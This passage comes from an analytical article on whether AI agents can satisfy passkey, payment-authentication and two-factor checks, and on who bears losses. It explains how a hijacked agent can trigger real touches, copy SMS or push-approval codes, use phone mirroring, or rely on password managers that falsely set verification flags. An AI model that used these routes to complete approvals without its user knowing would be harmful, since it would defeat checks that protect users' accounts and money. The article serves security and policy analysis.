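A skipped verification is much less harmful when the UV flag correctly records it, because the server can then detect the problem and reject the registration. A developer posting as philomathic life requested a new passkey with verification required on an iPhone running iOS 18.5. Apple's Passwords application created the passkey without verifying anyone, when it should have returned an error, but it left the UV flag at 0. Google Password Manager on an Android phone performed the check and set the flag to 1.

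### Authenticators that exist for testing

Developers need to test passkey logins thousands of times without having a person touch a key each time. W3C's standard therefore includes virtual authenticators, which are programs that a testing tool creates inside the browser. One setting decides whether every request for the user's consent succeeds, and it is on by default. Another decides whether every verification succeeds. With both on, and with support for verification enabled, the virtual authenticator can set both the presence and verification flags (the byte 0x05) without a person.

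According to Selenium's *Class VirtualAuthenticatorOptions* documentation, tests of presence in the popular automation library also succeed immediately unless the developer changes the setting.

A virtual authenticator doesn't let an agent use its user's existing passkeys. Turning on Chrome's virtual environment disconnects the browser from real authenticators, according to Chrome for Developers, and a virtual authenticator starts without any of the user's keys. The risk is in registration, because a website that lets any logged-in user add a passkey may be unable to tell whether the new one belongs to a phone or to a test program. The account could then have a passkey whose UP and UV flags are set without a person's involvement. Requiring a login with an existing passkey before adding another would help, but the protection would be only as reliable as the existing authenticator's test of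 the user.

### What attestation adds

The standard uses attestation to give a website evidence about the authenticator. When a user registers a passkey, the authenticator can include a statement signed with a key that its manufacturer installed. The website checks this signature against the manufacturer's certificate to identify the authenticator's model. It can then look up whether that model has a touch sensor and how well it protects its keys. A virtual authenticator can't produce such a statement for a real model because it doesn't have the manufacturer's key.

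W3C says a website can use attestation to judge whether the UV flag is authentic. Without attestation, the authenticator "provides no guarantees about its operation". The authenticator data also contain a model number at registration, but any software can send any number. Yubico, which makes security keys, similarly warns in its developer documentation that the flag for passkeys that can be backed up is a hint unless trusted attestation supports it.

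Most phones and laptops provide no attestation for passkeys, according to Kosuke Koiwai, a participant in the discussion that Nico started. Even where it is available, attestation is poorly suited to synced passkeys. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), a study of the 100,000 most popular websites, describes how services from Apple, Google and Microsoft synchronize passkeys across a user's devices, whereas an older kind of credential stays on one hardware token. Proof that a particular phone created a passkey is little evidence about the tablet that uses it a year later. Attestation certificates can also help websites track people.

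An employer that mails the same model of security key to all its staff can require attestation fairly easily. A rail company that required attestation would lock out most of its customers' passkeys, so it probably wouldn't do that for a £40 ticket.

Even perfect attestation describes only the device, not each login. It can show that a passkey belongs to a security key with a real touch sensor, so a UP flag of 1 means the sensor was physically touched. It doesn't identify who touched it or show whether they knew what they were approving.

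### Passkeys that appear without a touch

The standard allows UP to be 0 in one situation, called conditional creation, which Apple markets as automatic passkey upgrades. If the user has already agreed to it, a website can ask the browser to create a passkey without showing a prominent dialog, usually just after a login with a saved password. The authenticator normally neither tests for the user's presence nor verifies the user.

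Apple at first set the UP flag to 1 in these cases. In May 2024, Pascoe (2024), in *[WebAuthn] Set user presence flag to false when performing conditional create*, set it to 0 instead because the software had not explicitly tested for presence. Nico noticed the result a year later, when a server began to reject new passkeys from Apple devices because both flags were 0. Tim Cappalli, one of the standard's editors, replied that Apple was following the standard, that Google Password Manager had the feature too, and that websites requesting it should expect both flags to be 0. He recommended it only for sites with modest security needs.

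The agent could well have triggered such an upgrade when it first visited the rail site and logged in with the saved password. If the company had asked for a quiet upgrade, the user might have come back from lunch to find a new passkey in their password manager. The flags byte for this new synced passkey would be 0x58, which adds 64 because the new public key is attached and 8 and 16 because the passkey is synced. The user-presence and user-verification bits would both be 0.

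This seems a fairly good outcome, because the passkey goes to the user's own password manager and the byte correctly records that no person was present. Using the passkey to log in later still requires a test of presence. However, the assumption that the user has agreed is weak. A password login used to be decent evidence that the account's owner was there and might want a passkey, but an agent's login isn't.

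In the same discussion, Koiwai pointed out that without attestation, the authenticator doesn't sign its response when it creates a passkey, so the browser or an extension could change the flags before they reach the server. At login, the authenticator signs the flags, so any change would invalidate the signature.

Arshad Noor, who has worked on this kind of login system for decades, objected that the founders of the standard had never discussed making presence optional. Noor blamed the large platform companies for weakening a strong system, which Cappalli called fearmongering. Noor is right that UP once had a simpler meaning, but a truthful 0 for UP does less damage than the false 1 that some password managers send for UV.

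### A real touch for the agent's request

In another case, the user has a good security key with attestation and a touch sensor. When the agent reaches the login page, the key starts to blink. The user remembers the train to York and touches the key, so every check succeeds and every flag is true.

But the user has little idea what they have approved. A key without a screen can only blink, whether the request is for a login, a change of email address or the deletion of an account. The browser's prompt shows the site's name but usually not the action. An agent that works through the operating system may also control much of the rest of the screen. If hijacked, the agent could start a passkey request at the real rail site for the attacker's purposes just when the user expects to log in there.

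W3C describes a login signature as an assertion that the user "requesting this transaction" is the one who agreed to create the passkey. That description fits this case badly, because the agent made the request and the user only touched the key. W3C also warns that when someone can send requests to an authenticator from a distance, users "can be tricked into authorizing remotely initiated malicious requests", even if the authenticator tests for presence. The standard's main safeguard is that a key should be physically close to the computer, so that an attacker has to be close too. A hijacked agent gets around this because it's already running on the computer.

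Some developers deliberately require a person's touch as part of the agent's work. *Passkeys just in time authorization for AI agents in action*, by embesozzi, demonstrates a system for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a sensitive action waits until a person approves it with a passkey in the same terminal window. TwoGenIdentity's *Passkeys 360°* advertises a similar product and says the challenge is tied to the exact operation.

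Tying the challenge to the operation is an improvement because the server can refuse to treat an approval for deleting a test file as permission to delete a database. But the user can't read the challenge, which looks like a string of random characters. Unless the key has its own screen, they have to rely on the description on the computer's screen, which in this setup appears in the window where the agent is working. If that description is inaccurate, the user can approve an operation without knowing what it does.

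People may also come to touch the key out of habit. A user whose agent asks for 20 approvals a day gets used to seeing the key blink. A hijacked agent might add to this. In Hossen's experiments with consent screens, the agents often recommended that the user grant the approval the attacker wanted, even after the service had blocked it.

### Can an agent use a passkey?

Companies that sell login products disagree about whether agents can use passkeys. *AI Agents Authentication* (Delitz, 2025), written for the passkey company Corbado, calls direct use of passkeys by agents "technically impossible by design". The newsletter *Claude Code, OpenClaw, ChatGPT Agent & Passkeys* summarizes that article and goes further, calling the user's gesture cryptographic proof of human presence that no software agent can fake. *What are passkeys for AI agents*, from Notte, which sells browser tools for agents,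 also describes passkeys and agents as incompatible today.

On the other side, Transmit Security's *How AI Agents Operate Passkeys With No Human in the Loop* advertised a live demonstration for banks. The company argues in the notice that a successful passkey login may no longer show whether a person is operating the session. Transmit Security sells identity and fraud products, so it profits if banks worry about this, just as Corbado profits if they trust passkeys. The notice leaves out the most important detail, which is the authenticator used in the demonstration.

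Delitz's argument is mostly right for the agents it covers, which run on a company's servers. Such an agent can't touch a key in the user's pocket or put a finger on the user's phone. Notte adds that a fresh browser in the cloud doesn't hold the user's passkeys. Both points hold because people usually keep passkeys on their own devices, but the standard doesn't require that. W3C explicitly allows an authenticator to create or store its keys on a server.

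Whether an agent on the user's own computer can pass these checks depends on the authenticator. "Impossible" is fair for a security key's touch sensor and for a fingerprint reader, provided that the device doesn't fall back to a PIN. It's too strong for a PIN dialog that accepts synthesized input. It's wrong for an unlocked password manager that sets the UV flag without verifying the user and accepts a click as proof of presence, if the agent can make that click. Transmit Security's headline is therefore believable for some software authenticators, but it would be misleading as a description of passkeys in general.

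The newsletter's phrase "cryptographic proof of human presence" is wrong for every type. The cryptography proves that the holder of a private key signed a byte. The byte's value for presence comes from a sensor or a piece of software, and the signature doesn't prove that the value is correct. The newsletter also overstates the danger when it claims that the whole security model would collapse if an agent could fake the gesture. Passkeys would still resist fake websites, and a thief who broke into the rail company's server would still find only public keys.

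The standard's writers seem to have assumed a human operator. When someone proposed a use without one, Weeden (2023), a contributor from IBM, replied that the interface was for browsers "operated by humans" and that its requirement for user presence ruled the proposal out. That was a sensible reason to reject a feature, but the requirement doesn't stop software from setting the presence flag without a human present. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, now says that agents break the assumption of a human at the keyboard, and the alliance has started a working group on the problem.

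Both Delitz and the newsletter recommend that the user log in with a passkey and then give the agent limited, temporary access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Finally Get Access Without the Password* describes an existing version of this for passwords. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which login Claude is requesting and why, and fills in the password only after the user provides a fingerprint. Claude never sees the password, and its access ends with the task. This is a better use of a fingerprint than responding to an unexplained blink, because the user learns what the request is for.

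Transmit Security's point about sessions applies even to the best security key. UP and UV cover only the moment when the authenticator signs a challenge. After that, the server typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the user logged in, and the authenticator is no longer involved. A person can touch the key at noon and leave the agent to use the account until evening. The rail company could ask for another touch before it takes the payment, but the agent would trigger that request too, and the key would blink without showing the price.

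## Payments confirmed by a tap

Unlike a security key's blinking light, a payment prompt usually shows the price. The law requires this for many online payments in the European Union and the UK. Under rules called strong customer authentication (SCA), a bank must check the payer with two kinds of evidence, and the payer must be told the amount and the recipient. A browser's record of a click and an ordinary passkey login contain neither detail. An agent can still get the wrong purchase through, because the payment is checked against what the payer approved, and the agent may have chosen what the payer saw.

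### What an agent needs for each confirmation

The simplest confirmation is a "Buy now" button on a site that has stored the customer's card. Pressing it sends a request to the shop's server, which asks its payment company to charge the card. An agent can make the purchase by clicking the button and, like any other click on a web page, this is little evidence that a human was present.

The bank may require more evidence before it pays. For card payments, it gets this through 3-D Secure, the protocol a shop uses to ask the card's issuer whether the buyer is the cardholder. The shop sends details of the purchase and the buyer's device. If the issuer approves the payment without a challenge, the agent doesn't have to do anything else. Otherwise, the issuer asks the buyer to do something such as type in a code from a text message or open a banking app (PYMNTS, *Payment Processors Compete on Checkout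 With Passkeys*, 2026). An agent can type in the code if it can read it, and it can press "Approve" in a banking app on a device it controls.

A phone wallet such as Apple Pay requires a physical action to confirm a payment. On recent iPhones, the user presses the side button twice and looks at the camera. An agent on a laptop can open the wallet's payment sheet with a click, but it can't press a button on the side of a phone or supply a face. A confirmed payment is therefore good evidence that a person was there, although it doesn't show that the person read the name of the shop.

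Passkey prompts are a newer way to confirm payments. PYMNTS reported in November that Adyen and Checkout.com, which process payments for shops, were adding them so that returning customers could sometimes skip the bank's own screen. As with a login, the authenticator determines whether an agent could confirm with a click or would need a person to touch a sensor. If the prompt uses W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation, which extends WebAuthn to payments, the browser displays the amount and payee in its own dialog, and the authenticator signs both.

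### Two elements and a code

SCA comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details, and the UK has kept largely the same rules. A bank has to apply SCA when a customer opens a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud.

The check needs at least two of knowledge (such as a PIN), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). They have to be independent, so that breaking one doesn't weaken the other, which is difficult when both are on one device. A successful check produces an authentication code, which the customer may never see. Nobody should be able to forge the code, and the bank accepts it only once.

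The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (2025) reported that strong customer authentication had helped reduce payment fraud, but that fraudsters were adapting. Their data end in 2024, before shopping agents were common.

The rules are written as if the customer were human. For example, a banking session has to end after five minutes "without activity by the payer". The bank's server receives only clicks and requests, so an agent that kept clicking could probably keep the session open for hours.

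The regulation also has exemptions. Those that matter most for online shopping allow a bank to skip SCA but don't force it to:

- **Small payments.** The payment is no more than €30, and earlier ones since the last check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.
- **Trusted beneficiaries.** The payee is on a list that the customer has set up through their own bank, using SCA.
- **Recurring payments.** The customer has already authenticated the first in a series with the same amount and payee.
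- **Low-risk payments.** The provider's real-time analysis finds nothing suspicious, its fraud rate is low enough, and the amount is under a limit that depends on that rate.

When an exemption applies, the agent's click on "Buy now" may be the only confirmation. A bank that tracks the number of small payments rather than their total value could let an agent make five €30 purchases, €150 in all, without checking anyone.

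The low-risk exemption excludes payments that show abnormal spending or behavior, so it is less useful to agents than it looks. Fraud systems often raise an alert when many payment requests arrive in quick succession, and Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that an agent can legitimately produce this pattern in seconds. Agents may therefore face more checks than people do. These checks inconvenience users, but they are fairly useful until banks get better at recognizing agents.

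### An €80 ticket from the wrong seller

For remote payments, SCA has an extra requirement called dynamic linking. The European Commission's regulation divides it into four parts:

1. The payer learns the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The code the bank accepts matches the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

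The bank also has to protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its introduction in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures. With a signature, the calculation could look like this:

code = Sign(key, amount ‖ payee ‖ one-time number)

As with a passkey login, changing any part of the signed data means that the signature no longer matches.

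Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an €80 ticket from a French rail company, Loire Rail. The agent follows an advertisement and ends up at Loire Rail Tickets, an unrelated reseller that also charges €80 and sends a voucher of doubtful value. The agent presses "Pay", and the user's phone shows a prompt from the bank to approve a payment of €80.00 to Loire Rail Tickets. The user expects to pay €80 for a train ticket, so they approve it.

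The table compares this mistake with three others.

| What goes wrong | What the user approves | What reaches the bank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong seller before the prompt appears | €80 to Loire Rail Tickets | €80 to Loire Rail Tickets | The payment goes through unless the user notices the name |
| Malware changes the payee after the approval | €80 to Loire Rail | €80 to a stranger | The bank has to reject it |
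| The seller raises the price after the approval | €80 to Loire Rail | €95 to Loire Rail | The bank has to reject it |
| The agent picks the wrong date | €80 to Loire Rail | €80 to Loire Rail | The payment goes through, and the prompt doesn't mention the date |

Dynamic linking works well against anyone who alters a payment between the approval and the bank. It doesn't catch earlier mistakes, because the code is specific to the payee "agreed to by the payer", and here the user agreed to the reseller. The bank has no record of what the user told the agent, so it has nothing else to compare the payment with.

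Only the person reading the screen is left to catch the error, and they are badly placed to do it. The amount is right, and the name looks right. Someone who had chosen the shop would at least know which website they had been on. The name on a card payment is also often that of a parent company or payment processor, so customers learn to ignore odd names.

Even this protection is lost if the agent can approve the bank's prompt itself. An agent that hasn't been hijacked might compare the name with the user's request and stop, but a hijacked one would approve the payment, and the code would still be valid.

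### Does a person have to be there?

No SCA rule explicitly requires a human to be present when a payment goes through. Freshfields says the current rules don't explicitly address authentication that a non-human initiates, and that firms may need to ask regulators for guidance. But according to Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents*, SCA still applies when an agent starts a payment for someone, unless an exemption or exclusion covers it.

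Lawyers have suggested several ways to satisfy the rules without involving the user in every purchase. David Tilbury, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, suggests that the user could complete SCA once, when enrolling the agent, to authorize it to act for them from then on. Alternatively, the agent could hold a token, a stand-in for the card details, that records the user's earlier authentication. Freshfields suggests similar tokens that expire and cover only certain purchases.

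This is convenient but hard to reconcile with dynamic linking. When the user enrolls the agent, nobody knows what it will buy, from whom or at what price, so no code can be specific to the amount and the payee. Tilbury himself notes that the payer has to be aware of both. The bank can also accept each code only once. Enrollment could still prove who the user is and which agent they chose, but the later payments would seem to need either their own authentication or an exemption.

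The regulation allows one code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and the named payees. A user could therefore approve €80 to Loire Rail and €120 to a hotel in one step and leave the agent to carry out both. They couldn't approve "a nice weekend in Lyon for under €300" this way, because that request names no payees.

The trusted-beneficiary exemption, which Tilbury also suggests, fits agents better. If Loire Rail is on the user's list, the agent can buy the ticket without a prompt. A payment to a different payee, such as Loire Rail Tickets, would not be exempt, so the bank would normally ask for approval. A user who wasn't expecting a prompt has a good reason to read it. The list doesn't help if the agent buys the wrong thing from the right shop, for example by following a hidden instruction to add a gift card.

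Another proposal is to treat an agent's purchases as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), payments a shop triggers under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription. These can go through without SCA each time. Ashurst lists them among the exemptions and exclusions that could apply to some agent payments. *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that an ordinary purchase through an agent wouldn't qualify under the Payment Services Regulation (PSR), part of the EU's planned replacement for PSD2.

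Berryman first argues that when a customer tells an agent "buy me this", the customer triggers the payment, not the shop. The PSR's definition also requires the customer to have given a mandate to the payee, but people usually give it to the agent. And the PSR lifts SCA only for payments that happen without the payer's involvement. A shop can mark a 3-D Secure request to suggest otherwise, but the mark is only the sender's own description of the payment.

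This seems right for a one-off ticket. Berryman accepts that a standing mandate to the merchant itself would work, so a commuter could authorize Loire Rail to charge for each week's tickets. But the argument rests on a text that isn't yet law, and PSD2 doesn't define a merchant-initiated transaction, which leaves more room for disagreement today.

On the most natural reading of the current rules, the payer must authenticate a specific amount and payee unless an exemption applies. It isn't clear that the payer must also be at the keyboard when the agent presses "Pay". For example, they could approve €80 to Loire Rail at breakfast and let the agent complete the purchase at noon. But the rules don't appear to allow an open-ended permission that replaces every later authentication.

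Some payment programs rely more on limits than on repeated approvals. Freshfields describes card-network schemes that give the agent a single-purpose token and let the consumer set controls on spending and use. It also describes prefunded "AI wallets" that let the agent spend up to a capped budget. A €100 cap would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it wouldn't stop an €80 payment to the wrong seller. Other programs still require the customer to confirm each purchase.

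### What regulators have said

UK authorities have mostly asked questions so far. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider whether payment regulation needed to change for AI agents, which Payment Expert (2026) called its most concrete policy commitment on the technology. The Treasury then asked about authentication and liability for agent payments in a consultation from July 14 to October 6, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA announced plans in October for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. UK authorities have not yet specified what a bank should do when an agent answers its prompt.

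The EU is replacing PSD2 with two laws. The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will contain the rules on how payment companies treat customers, including strong customer authentication (SCA), and will apply directly in every member state. A new directive, PSD3, will cover licensing and supervision. Arthur Cox, a law firm, says the new rules clarify when SCA applies and how to treat merchant-initiated payments. The rules also bar banks from offering only authentication methods that depend on a smartphone.

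Neither law is in force, and both are late. Clifford Chance (2026) expected formal adoption in the spring of 2026 and publication by early summer. But the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its positions only on October 29, by 27 votes to 0, according to the Council voting results reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament still has to vote at second reading, although the chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) mentions no vote on either law in its summary of the late-November session. PSD2 therefore still governs the €80 ticket.

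The new laws may not settle much for agents. Ashurst complained that the drafts of PSD3 mentioned AI only once, in connection with preventing fraud.

Royal Bank of Canada has blocked customers' third-party agents from direct access to its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The block lets the bank avoid some hard questions about consent, as long as it can recognize the agents.

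### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Under PSD2, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and the bank generally has to refund an unauthorized one. Whether the user consented will therefore decide most disputes about agents. In the Loire Rail example, that depends on how the agent completed the payment.

If the user read the prompt carelessly and approved it in person, they probably authorized the payment. They bear the loss at first, but they can ask the reseller for a refund or ask the card issuer to dispute the charge.

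If the agent pressed "Buy now" and the bank skipped SCA under an exemption, the user is in a stronger position. Under PSD2, a payer whose bank didn't require SCA bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. But this payment may not count as unauthorized, because the user asked for an €80 train ticket and got something similar, though from a seller they never chose. Ashurst says it is unclear who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads an instruction. Pinsent Masons likewise reports that there is no guidance for cases where an agent pays the wrong merchant or orders too much.

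Customers must also give consent in the form they have agreed with their own bank. Ashurst warns that an agreement with a shop or the agent's provider to let the agent use the card may not be enough. Read literally, this rule could make even a purchase the customer wanted unauthorized. Few customers would dispute the payment for a train ticket they wanted, but some might claim it was unauthorized after missing the train.

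The user's position is weakest if they gave the agent the PIN or code it used to pass the bank's challenge. Customers have to take "all reasonable steps" to keep such credentials safe, and their contracts often forbid sharing them. PSD2 normally limits a customer's share of the loss from a stolen card or credentials to €50, but the limit doesn't apply if the customer was grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving an AI agent a PIN is grossly negligent, though that argument will get weaker as banks and card networks encourage people to shop with agents.

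In each of these disputes, the bank's evidence is a record of the payment, which typically includes the card or token, the device, the time, the amount, the payee and the result of the authentication. If the agent works in the user's own browser, the device and login are the user's, and if it answers the challenge correctly, so are the authentication elements. The record can be the same whether the user made the payment, the user delegated it, or a hijacked agent made it for an attacker.

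Under PSD2, when a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. This rule helps a customer whose card a thief has used, since the customer can say they had nothing to do with the payment. A customer who installed an AI agent, logged it in and asked it to buy a ticket has a harder case to make.

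Banks also face dishonest customers who blame the agent for purchases they regret. Troy Mann of FIS, which supplies technology to banks, says the next questions are who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026). Card payments don't routinely include this information, but EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is working on a way to share it.

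The UK's rules on bank-transfer scams are one possible model for sharing the losses. When a fraudster tricks a consumer into sending money, the sending bank usually has to reimburse them, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud through agents in a similar way, and warns that the cost to payment companies could be large because agents can pay so quickly. The analogy fits a hijacked agent better than one that chose the wrong shop, because there may be no fraudster when an agent makes a mistake.

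Private schemes may fill part of the gap sooner. In April 2026 American Express launched the first protection from a card network for purchases by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Tilbury recommends that contracts define when an agent is acting for the consumer and how the parties will divide losses. These parties now include the company that developed the model and the one that deployed it, as well as the shop and the payment provider.

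Tilbury also wants businesses to keep detailed logs of what the agent received, what it produced and which payment instruction followed. Such a log could show that the user asked for Loire Rail and that the agent paid someone else, which the bank's record can't. But the company that runs the agent would often keep the log, and it might have to pay if the log showed a mistake.

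## Two-factor approvals on the device the agent controls

Banks and many other websites ask for two factors, such as a password and an approval on a phone, because a thief who has one often lacks the other. Someone who buys a list of stolen passwords doesn't also get the owners' phones. The protection works as long as the two factors don't fail together. If one agent can both type the password and approve the login, an attacker who hijacks that agent gets past both.

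### What the second factor is worth

Let A mean that an attacker gets past the password, and B that they get past the approval on the phone. The chance of both is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

These numbers are invented. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of learning a user's password in a given year and a 1% chance of getting an approval from the phone. If knowing the password doesn't make the phone easier to reach, the chance of both is 0.02%, or one account in 5,000. Now suppose the user lets an agent operate both the website and the approval app, and there is a 1% chance that someone hijacks the agent during the year.

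| Attack | Calculation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A thief gets the password and the phone approval separately | 2% × 1% | 0.02% |
| Someone hijacks an agent that operates both | 1% × 100% | 1% |
| Someone hijacks an agent on the laptop, and the user approves one unwanted request in ten on a separate phone | 1% × 10% | 0.1% |

The 1% chance of a hijacking that reaches both factors is 50 times the chance of a thief stealing both. The phone approval does nothing to reduce that risk, because whoever controls the agent gets the approval every time. The agent therefore gives attackers a much easier way in, though the second factor still stops most thieves who have only a password.

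When the agent can't control the phone, the risk from hijacking falls by a factor of ten, entirely because the user refuses nine in ten unwanted requests. That refusal rate is the least certain number here, since a user who expects the agent to need approvals may grant nearly all of them.

### Codes, taps and fingerprints

The table assumes the agent can read the whole screen and tap or click anywhere on it. The answers follow from how each method works, but individual apps may add obstacles, such as blocking screenshots.

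| Second factor | Can the agent complete it on its own device? | What changes on a second device it can't operate? |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | Yes, if it can open the message | A person has to pass on the code |
| Code by email | Yes, if it can open the mailbox | Nothing, if the mailbox also opens on the agent's device |
| Code from an authenticator app | Yes, if it can open the app | A person has to pass on the code |
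| Push approval with one tap | Yes | A person has to tap, but may do so out of habit |
| Push approval with a number to enter | Yes, by copying the number | A person has to enter the number |
| Fingerprint or face | No, unless a PIN also works and the agent has it | The agent can't enter the PIN either |

When a company texts a login code, entering it correctly shows only that whoever is logging in could read the message. An agent on the phone can open the message and copy the code into the login page. Emailed codes are weaker still, because most people can open their email on every device they own.

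Circle, which offers digital-currency wallets for agents to pay from, sends its login codes by email. Its login instructions include the warning "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet and change its spending policies, so an agent with access to the user's email could raise its own spending limit. Circle is less strict in another guide, where it explains that only the user receives the code by default, but that an agent with access to the inbox "can authenticate on your behalf".

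An authenticator app doesn't receive a code from anyone. The app and the website share a secret key, and each of them computes the code from that key and the clock:

code = shorten(f(key, current time period))

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limits the time period for an authenticator app's code to two minutes and allows codes as short as six digits. The code isn't sent over the phone network, so a thief can't intercept it there, but an agent that can open the app can still read it off the screen.

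Some users keep the secret key in a password manager, next to the password. Developer documentation from the AI company H Company explains how an agent can use such a vault. The software fills in the code without showing it to the agent's model, so the model can't leak it. But the password and the code now come from the same vault, at the same agent's request. For codes that arrive by text or email, the developer can write a small program that either asks a person for the code in a chat channel or fetches the message automatically. The website receives the same digits either way, so the code doesn't show whether a person was involved.

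A one-tap push approval is the easiest kind for an agent to complete, because it only has to press "Approve". If the request goes to a separate phone, a person has to press it, but people approve requests too readily. In an "authentication fatigue" attack, someone who already has the password sends repeated requests until the owner approves one to make them stop.

Number matching was a response to users approving logins they hadn't started. The login page displays a number, and the user has to enter it on their phone. This works well against an attacker at another computer, because the user can't see the number. But a hijacked agent starts the login on the user's own laptop, where the user can see the number and may well mistake the login for one they wanted. If the agent also controls the phone, it can copy the number to it.

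A fingerprint or face is the only factor here that an agent can't supply, even on a device it controls. But NIST requires services to offer an alternative to anyone who can't or doesn't want to use biometrics, and on a phone that is often the screen-unlock PIN. If the approval accepts that PIN as typed input, an agent that knows it may not need the biometric. As with passkeys, a biometric check also doesn't show whether the person understood the request.

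### When the second device is also on the laptop

Much of a phone is often already accessible from the user's laptop, though the user may think of the two as separate. Google's and Apple's messaging apps can show a phone's texts on a computer. Apple's iPhone Mirroring puts the phone's whole screen in a window on a Mac and passes clicks and keystrokes back to the phone, and Microsoft's Phone Link does something similar on Windows for some Android phones.

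Suppose the rail company texts a login code while the user is making lunch. The agent can't reach the user's phone, but the text also appears in a window on the laptop. An agent that works through the operating system can read it and finish the login. An agent limited to web pages can do so only if the messages open in a browser tab, as they do with webmail and the web version of Google Messages.

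Mirroring the whole screen goes further, because it lets an agent on the laptop click the phone's "Approve" button. The iPhone stays locked during mirroring, so a person standing next to it might not notice the approval. A click in the mirrored window still can't pass a check that requires a finger on the phone's sensor.

Any of these features can therefore move an approval from the right-hand column of the table to the middle one. The website cannot easily detect this, because it sent the code to the correct phone number and received the correct code back. The user may have switched on the feature years earlier, to answer texts on a full-size keyboard, and forgotten about it.

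A small device that only displays codes avoids this problem because it has no messages or screen to mirror. According to *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026), such tokens keep their secret safe from malware on the user's other devices. But someone has to make, issue and replace the tokens, and users have to carry them and sometimes forget. The user also still types the code into the laptop, and the token doesn't show what the code will approve.

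### What the rules require

European payment rules allow both elements of strong customer authentication on one phone. Under Article 9 of the technical standards, which the UK keeps in its own rulebook as the FCA's *Article 9 Independence of the elements*, a breach of one element must not compromise the reliability of the others. If the customer uses an element or the authentication code through a "multi-purpose device", such as a phone or tablet, the bank must also limit the risk from someone compromising that device. Its measures must include ways to ensure that nobody has altered the device or its software, and separated secure execution environments, which keep sensitive operations apart from the device's other software.

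These measures are better suited to stopping malware that tampers with a banking app than to stopping an agent that uses the app normally. An agent with permission to tap the screen hasn't altered the app or anything else. The secure environment can protect the bank's signing key and still sign the payment when the agent taps "Approve". A bank could have every listed measure in place while one program completes both halves of the check.

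It's less clear whether such a bank would meet the article's general requirement. The elements hardly seem independent if an attacker can get both by hijacking one agent. But the article requires independence "in terms of technology, algorithms and parameters", and a bank might read that as covering its own system, not the customer's choice of agent. A regulator might also not count an agent the customer installed as a compromise of the device, at least until someone hijacks it.

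The US guidance, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), is more specific about methods. It applies to people who log in to government systems, so it doesn't bind banks or rail companies. It defines an out-of-band check as one that uses a second channel between the service and the user's device, such as a text message or an app notification. Both channels may end on the same device, but the person logging in must take part in any transfer of information between them.

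An agent that copies a code from a text message into the browser moves information from one channel to the other. If the user is busy with something else, it is hard to call this user participation, though one could argue that the user participated by giving the agent the task. The rule does not specify whether that is enough.

On the individual methods, NIST takes these positions:

- **Email.** Services can't use it for out-of-band authentication at all.
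- **Texts and phone calls.** Services can use them only with restrictions. They have to offer an alternative, and should look for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card.
- **Push approvals.** A tap alone isn't enough. The user has to carry a secret from one channel to the other, for example by typing a number or scanning a QR code.
- **Authenticator-app codes.** Services can use them, but they don't protect against fake websites, because a user can type the code into the wrong page.

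According to NIST's *Change Log*, the new edition no longer allows push approvals in which the user only compares a number on the two channels, because people were tapping "Approve" without comparing anything. Choosing the right number from a short list isn't enough either, since the user might guess it.

NIST wants the user to transfer the secret from one channel to the other so that the service can be more confident that the person is "actively participating" in the login. This rule works well against inattention, but it does little about an agent that operates both channels, because the agent can copy numbers repeatedly with few mistakes.

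### What banking malware did with the same access

Criminals have already used software to operate the phone that approves a payment. Android's accessibility services let an app read the screen and act for the user, which is necessary for people who rely on screen readers or voice control. A malicious app with the same permission can use the banking app much as the phone's owner would.

Taiwan's police described such a case in November 2026. According to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026), a fake video app installed a second, hidden program that repeatedly prompted the user to turn on the accessibility permission. With that permission, criminals could operate the phone remotely, record passwords, and read or delete texted codes. Between September and November 21, the police's fraud hotline received more than 100 reports of money missing from online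 accounts, totaling over NT$17.42 million. The malware may not explain all of the reports, since police found it on only some victims' phones and some logins came from unknown devices.

When criminals control a phone, the password and the texted code both pass through it. Moving the approval into the banking app doesn't help much if they can open that app too. IntelFusions' *Android trojan runs the fraud from your own phone* (2026) describes the same problem with the Android malware ToxicPanda 2.0. Banks judge a transfer partly by the device, network address and app session it comes from, and all three are correct when the transfer comes from the victim's own phone. Muncaster's *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps* (2026) indicates the scale of its makers' operation.

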